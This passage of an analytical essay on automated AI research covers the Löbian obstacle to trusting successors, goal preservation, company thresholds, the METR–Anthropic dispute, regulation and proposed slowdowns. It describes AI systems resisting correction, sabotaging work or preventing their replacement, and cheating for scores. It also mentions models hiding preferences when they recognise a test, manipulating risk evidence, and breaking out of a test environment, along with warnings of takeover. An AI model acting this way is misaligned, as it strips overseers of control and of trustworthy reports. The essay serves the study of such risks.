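and settles at $c/(c+e)$ instead of falling to zero. The table uses $e=0.001$.

| What people do | After 50 generations | After 500 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.1% | 60.6% | 0.7% |
| Catch 90% of losses at once, but never find the rest | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.7% |
| Repair a missing property with a 1% chance per generation | 96.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
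| Repair a missing property with a 50% chance per generation | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Checking each new system once only slows the decline, but a chance of repairing faults later stops it, even if that chance is just 1 per cent per generation. Companies do find and fix faults in their models, so Clark's calculation is a poor forecast for a process that people supervise.

But it could still apply to faults that no test detects. If a fifth of all losses are of this kind, they alone lower the chance of survival after 500 generations to 90 per cent, however quickly people repair the others. Automation can also weaken the repairs. An AI reviewer that descends from the flawed builder may have the same flaw. Lermen points out that automated oversight needs a reliable, aligned overseer, which alignment research is still trying to produce. In the extreme case, a capable misaligned system resists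 correction and $c$ falls to zero.

### Trusting a successor nobody can predict

A careful builder would want some assurance before creating a successor more capable than itself. It can't get this by predicting everything the successor will do, because a builder that could would be just as capable. The online article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they trusted it to try to win because they understood how it searched for moves.

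"Vingean reflection", named after Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about a system whose exact outputs one can't predict. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how a self-improving agent could do this reliably. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the underlying difficulty that a more capable helper has to be "bigger" than the agent it helps, so the smaller agent can hardly supervise it well.

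In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem for agents that act only on proof, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design are willing to build more agents of the same design, like a floor of identical tiles. The obstacle arises as follows:

1. The builder takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. The successor follows the same rule and uses the same $T$.
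2. The builder can't foresee the successor's actions. It knows only that whenever the successor acts, $T$ proves that the action is safe.
3. Let $S$ be the sentence "this action is safe", and let $\Box S$ mean "$T$ proves $S$". To trust the successor, the builder has to prove $\Box S\rightarrow S$, which says that if $T$ proves the action safe, it really is safe.
4. According to Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves $\Box S\rightarrow S$, then $T$ also proves $S$.
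5. So the builder can trust the successor's proof only if $T$ already proves the action safe without it. If $T$ could vouch for its own proofs of every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including $0=1$.

The builder would have to check each possible action in advance, which is what it wanted the successor for.

Löb's theorem looks odd, but its proof is short. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box S\rightarrow S$. Any system rich enough for arithmetic has a sentence $L$ that amounts to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $S$".

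1. If $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $S$". $T$ can also confirm that it has proved $L$, so it proves $S$. $T$ can follow this reasoning itself, and therefore proves $\Box L\rightarrow\Box S$.
2. Together with the assumption, this gives $\Box L\rightarrow S$.
3. That is exactly what $L$ states, so $T$ has now proved $L$.
4. Since $T$ has proved $L$, it also proves $\Box L$, and with step 2 it proves $S$.

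The problem also arises outside formal arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once they can express sentences like $L$, and proposes two alternatives that avoid the obstacle.

The simplest way around this problem is to build a successor that relies on a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation can then prove less than the one before. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can first prove certain convenient facts about their surroundings. *Embedded Agency* cautions that results like this cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold.

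Another option is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, serving as an assistant that proves theorems. Claude already works this way when it produces machine-checked proofs about software. The paper finds the problem much harder if the successor must act by itself, because the first agent then has to endorse all its judgements in advance.

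A builder could also accept less than proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents keep their properties. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* similarly requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

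Trained networks don't prove that their actions are safe, and companies release models on the basis of tests, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop a language model, or the company that owns it, from building a successor. The theorem bears more directly on designs like the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it has a proof that justifies the change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) extends this line of work to systems that must verify each modification before they accept it. It uses programs whose behaviour depends on their own description to show that no check can handle every conceivable modification. A company only needs a check that works for the modifications it considers, and it can reject the rest.

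The more general problem of trusting a system one can't predict still applies to trained networks, and in one respect it is worse. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search procedure and could point to the part that directed it towards winning. Nobody can yet point to the part of a large language model that sets its goals, so people have to base their confidence in a successor mostly on its past behaviour, even when it will face tasks that no earlier system could attempt.

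### Whether a builder would preserve its own goals

Subliminal learning does not require the teacher to intend it. But a builder that has goals of its own might also use its position to give its successor the same goals. A goal here is an outcome that a system works towards in many different situations, whether or not anyone intended it to.

An AI system that builds another would have a reason to give it the same goal. Suppose a builder's goal is to fix as many software bugs as possible. It can build a successor with the same goal, which would fix 1,000 bugs, or one whose goal is to write long reports, which would fix only 200. The first better serves the builder's goal, so the builder could choose it without any attachment to itself or wish to survive. Almost any goal would give a builder a similar reason to preserve that goal.

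What a system passes on depends on how it judges its successors. If it rated them by how well each met its own goal, not the builder's, it would favour successors with easy goals, such as writing one report a year. *The Self-Improvement Problem* cites formal work from 2016 about when a rational agent that can change its own goals will preserve or subvert them.

People would want a builder to pass on its goals if those goals include letting people correct it. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on tiling, gives this as one motivation for the theory. A safety constraint that a system would remove if it could offers little protection once that system designs its successors.

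There are good reasons to doubt that current models would try to preserve their goals. A model that learned to cheat for higher scores may have no aim beyond the task at hand, and a successor's behaviour doesn't affect its present score. Many trained traits also depend too much on context to count as goals. An extreme example is the preference for wolves, which mostly vanished when the introduction changed.

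A misaligned builder, like its developers, would have no reliable way to give a successor a particular goal. It might therefore prefer not to build a more capable system, as Good feared. That could slow the research, but it would also give the builder a reason to sabotage the work or prevent people from replacing it. Lermen expects misaligned, strongly superhuman systems to prevent people from replacing them.

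So far, the evidence that models can pass on traits by accident is much stronger than the evidence that they do so deliberately. Developers could test for deliberate transmission by asking a model to write training data for two successors, one that shares a trait with the model and one with the opposite trait. If the data for the opposite trait consistently worked less well, and the model wasn't simply worse at writing about that trait, that would be a warning sign. But a model that would otherwise favour its own trait might do both jobs equally well if it recognised the test.

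## Thresholds, disclosure and proposals to slow down

Several AI companies have set thresholds for AI R&D automation at which they would take extra precautions. For each threshold, a company has to specify what it measures, what level counts, who decides whether that level has been reached, and what happens then. If it leaves any of these open, it can decide later, when it knows which answer suits it.

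### Three companies' thresholds

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely.

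Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. A company moving at double the rate would achieve two years' growth, a factor of 81, in one year. If its training compute still only tripled, its methods would have to become 27 times as efficient. The cost of a fixed capability would then fall by 96 per cent in a year, compared with 67 per cent at the normal rate.

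OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI R&D. The sign of that could be a superhuman AI research scientist, or progress that stays five times as fast as in 2024 for several months, measured by improvements as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3.

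Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, also separates acceleration from full automation. The table compares OpenAI's highest levels with the other two companies' thresholds.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("Critical") | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly due to AI | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | AI has made progress "substantially" faster than in the past |
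| Automation | Replaces all research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Superhuman research scientist | Replaces any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| What follows | Outside review of any heavily redacted risk report; delays in some cases that depend on competitors | Safeguards even during development | Stronger security; approval before release and before risky internal use |

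A company that progresses twice as fast as before could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's, although the two use different baselines. Google gives no number. Its acceleration level applies only after AI has sped up progress, so it can't provide advance warning. Anthropic's threshold applies as soon as the company expects the pace of progress to double.

Google's rules are clearer about internal use. They count automating AI research as a "high-risk internal deployment", which needs approval once a model has reached one of these levels, but developing the model further doesn't need that approval. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, saying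 that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but nobody outside the company assessed it for self-improvement.

Anthropic has weakened the consequences of crossing a threshold. In its original policy, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

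The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that, past the threshold, every leading developer make a strong case that even top-tier states and the developer's own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since those systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these standards on its own, but it promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

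### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report but not the argument for it. It criticised the staff survey and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

The August report covered more capable models. Anthropic again found that its pace had not doubled, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE.

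METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

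METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold. By then Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the main threshold, for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who quotes that statement, concluded from METR's separate measurement of acceleration that Anthropic had already crossed the main threshold.

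Much of this disagreement arises because the policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be about whether it has crossed the threshold. If the estimated rate is 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true rate is above 2 is about 46 per cent. Anthropic would then report that it hasn't crossed the threshold if it required proof of a doubling, but that it may have if it had to rule one out. It could close this gap in the policy by treating the threshold as crossed unless it is 90 per cent confident that the rate is below 2. With the same standard error, any estimate above about 1.6 would then count as crossing the threshold.

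The difference between the public and private reports is harder to excuse, because readers of the public one didn't learn how close the judgment was. The warning to investors came later and may simply reflect newer models. Companies can also be held liable for misleading investors in a stock market filing, so they have a strong reason to mention a risk there.

Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. Two co-founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and responsible scaling officer Sam McCandlish, make the final decision. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but defended the redactions as commercially necessary. METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

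The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, although METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments. For the November review, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected the findings.

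Anthropic deserves credit for giving an outside reviewer access, and the reviewer then contradicted it. But its policy requires a full outside review only if the company itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold and the report is heavily redacted, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, asks for one. A less willing company with the same policy could avoid outside review by reporting 1.97 as "less than two".

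In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act as if they had crossed it when a model is obviously dangerous. Thresholds would then be more a guide to a company's thinking than a commitment.

OpenAI has also faced a dispute over its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In July 2026, some of its unreleased models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if this wasn't "Critical", OpenAI had to explain how its threshold worked. Another expert thought the level might require a more severe kind of attack. If experts can't agree whether an incident met the definition even after it happened, the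 definition is too vague to bind anyone.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

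A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. The law exempts the incident reports and the summaries from public records requests.

The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the market. It excludes research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also exempts a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A model that only does AI research inside the company could therefore fall outside the law, although the company might find this hard to argue if the model also helps run its products.

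Developers of models on the market that pose a "systemic risk" have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code covers loss of control and lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit both this code and California's law. The framework includes risk tiers for loss of control and a procedure for reporting incidents.

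Neither law requires a company to tell the public how much AI is speeding up its research, or to show, for example through comprehension audits, that its staff still understand the work. California also lets each company decide most of what its framework contains. A company can loosen its own rules if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### Limits stated in training compute

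Both laws use training compute to identify the models of most concern. California's limit is $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above $10^{25}$. Regulators can apply such a limit before anyone has tested the model, and it spares small developers. But the limit becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls.

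Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with $4\times10^{26}$ operations, four times California's limit. If the computation needed for that ability halves every eight months, the ability drops below California's limit after

$$8\times\log_2\frac{4\times10^{26}}{10^{26}}=16\text{ months}$$

and below the EU's after about 43. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, it takes only 7 and 19 months. Anyone could then train an equally dangerous model without reaching the limit.

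The thresholds still cover the leading companies, whose training runs keep growing. They work for deciding who has to report but are much less effective at containing a particular ability. Governments can lower them, but each reduction brings in more harmless models.

Both laws also leave out the experiments that lead up to a final training run, which use most of a company's research computing and are the work that research agents do. The laws count only the first training run and fine-tuning, plus the generation of synthetic data in the EU. A company could have AI systems run experiments for a year, find a much more efficient method, and use it in a final run below the limit.

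The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considers closed loops, in which AI systems improve AI systems without people, a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. Regulating such loops would address the danger more directly, but regulators would have to define how much human involvement keeps a loop from counting as closed, and approving every change without reading it shouldn't be enough.

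### The calls for a slowdown

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not specify when these tools should be used to slow development.

Anthropic has likewise called for a way to pause that others could verify. In September Amodei published an essay arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing as showing that the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own and wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry. He also finds that its core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't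 manage this.

These positions are consistent if, as Anthropic argues in its policy, slowing down alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead. They also mean that, until its competitors and at least one government agree to a slowdown, Anthropic gives up little by supporting one.

The most detailed plan comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP identifies three claims in the employees' letter: companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, this would be dangerous, and having the option to control its pace is a good response. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but thinks the other two claims rest more on qualitative arguments. It also notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmark data showed no recent acceleration as of August.

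IFP proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and treat these as thresholds. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move staff and chips to other work, such as running existing models for customers, building applications or doing safety research. Progress could still be much faster than today.

IFP's 23 recommendations are mostly preparations for such a decision:

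| Area | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | A federal law on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers |
| Government expertise | 3 | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Managing the risk | 1 | CAISI guidelines for rapid gains in capability |
| Verification | 6 | A data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify |
| Resilience | 2 | Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases |
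| Extending the American lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China |

Some researchers want much faster action. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are far better. The post also notes that many people are sceptical.

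### Whether a slowdown could work

A country that slows down may lose its lead to one that doesn't. If its rivals are six months behind, a six-month pause by that country alone could erase its lead. IFP proposes lengthening the lead first, to allow time for a later pause, and negotiating with China meanwhile. The tighter chip controls that would lengthen the lead also give China less reason to cooperate. But a longer lead is useful even if the talks fail, and the talks have little downside.

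Any agreement would also need verification. Large data centres are hard to hide, so governments could count chips. Pacing of the kind IFP proposes requires more, because the same chips can switch between running agents for customers and running research agents within a day. An inspector would have to establish what the chips are doing without seeing the company's secrets. This is why six of the recommendations concern verification, including prizes, test facilities and research programmes, and why no such agreement could start immediately. Verification will also get harder as AI methods improve, because a violator could do more with fewer chips.

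Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement among AI companies to train more slowly. American law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and such an agreement could count as one. A statute or government order would largely avoid this problem, so the employees had good reason to write to the government. Companies can also adopt the same precaution, as long as they don't coordinate.

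A slowdown could also delay new medicines and economic growth. IFP acknowledges this but argues that moving chips from research to running existing models could spread the benefits sooner. This works for benefits that today's models can deliver, but a patient who needs a discovery that only a later model could make would still have to wait. The case for a slowdown therefore still depends on how large the danger is.

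Narayanan doubts that the danger is close. In his view, delegating tasks, automating whole processes and making faster progress are different things, and none of them amounts to an intelligence explosion. AI already writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but their output has grown only moderately, and people still handle the work between tasks, which nobody can specify. If he is right, an "if-then" rule would do little harm, because no company would reach the threshold. Narayanan also wants to keep people involved as a safeguard, so he and the supporters of pacing agree more about what to protect than about how urgent it is.

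However, a conditional rule needs a good trigger to work. If the government set the trigger at a doubling of progress, a company at 1.97 times and its regulator could have the same argument that Anthropic and METR had, with far more money at stake. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Legislators could then see evidence unavailable to the public before deciding where to set a trigger.
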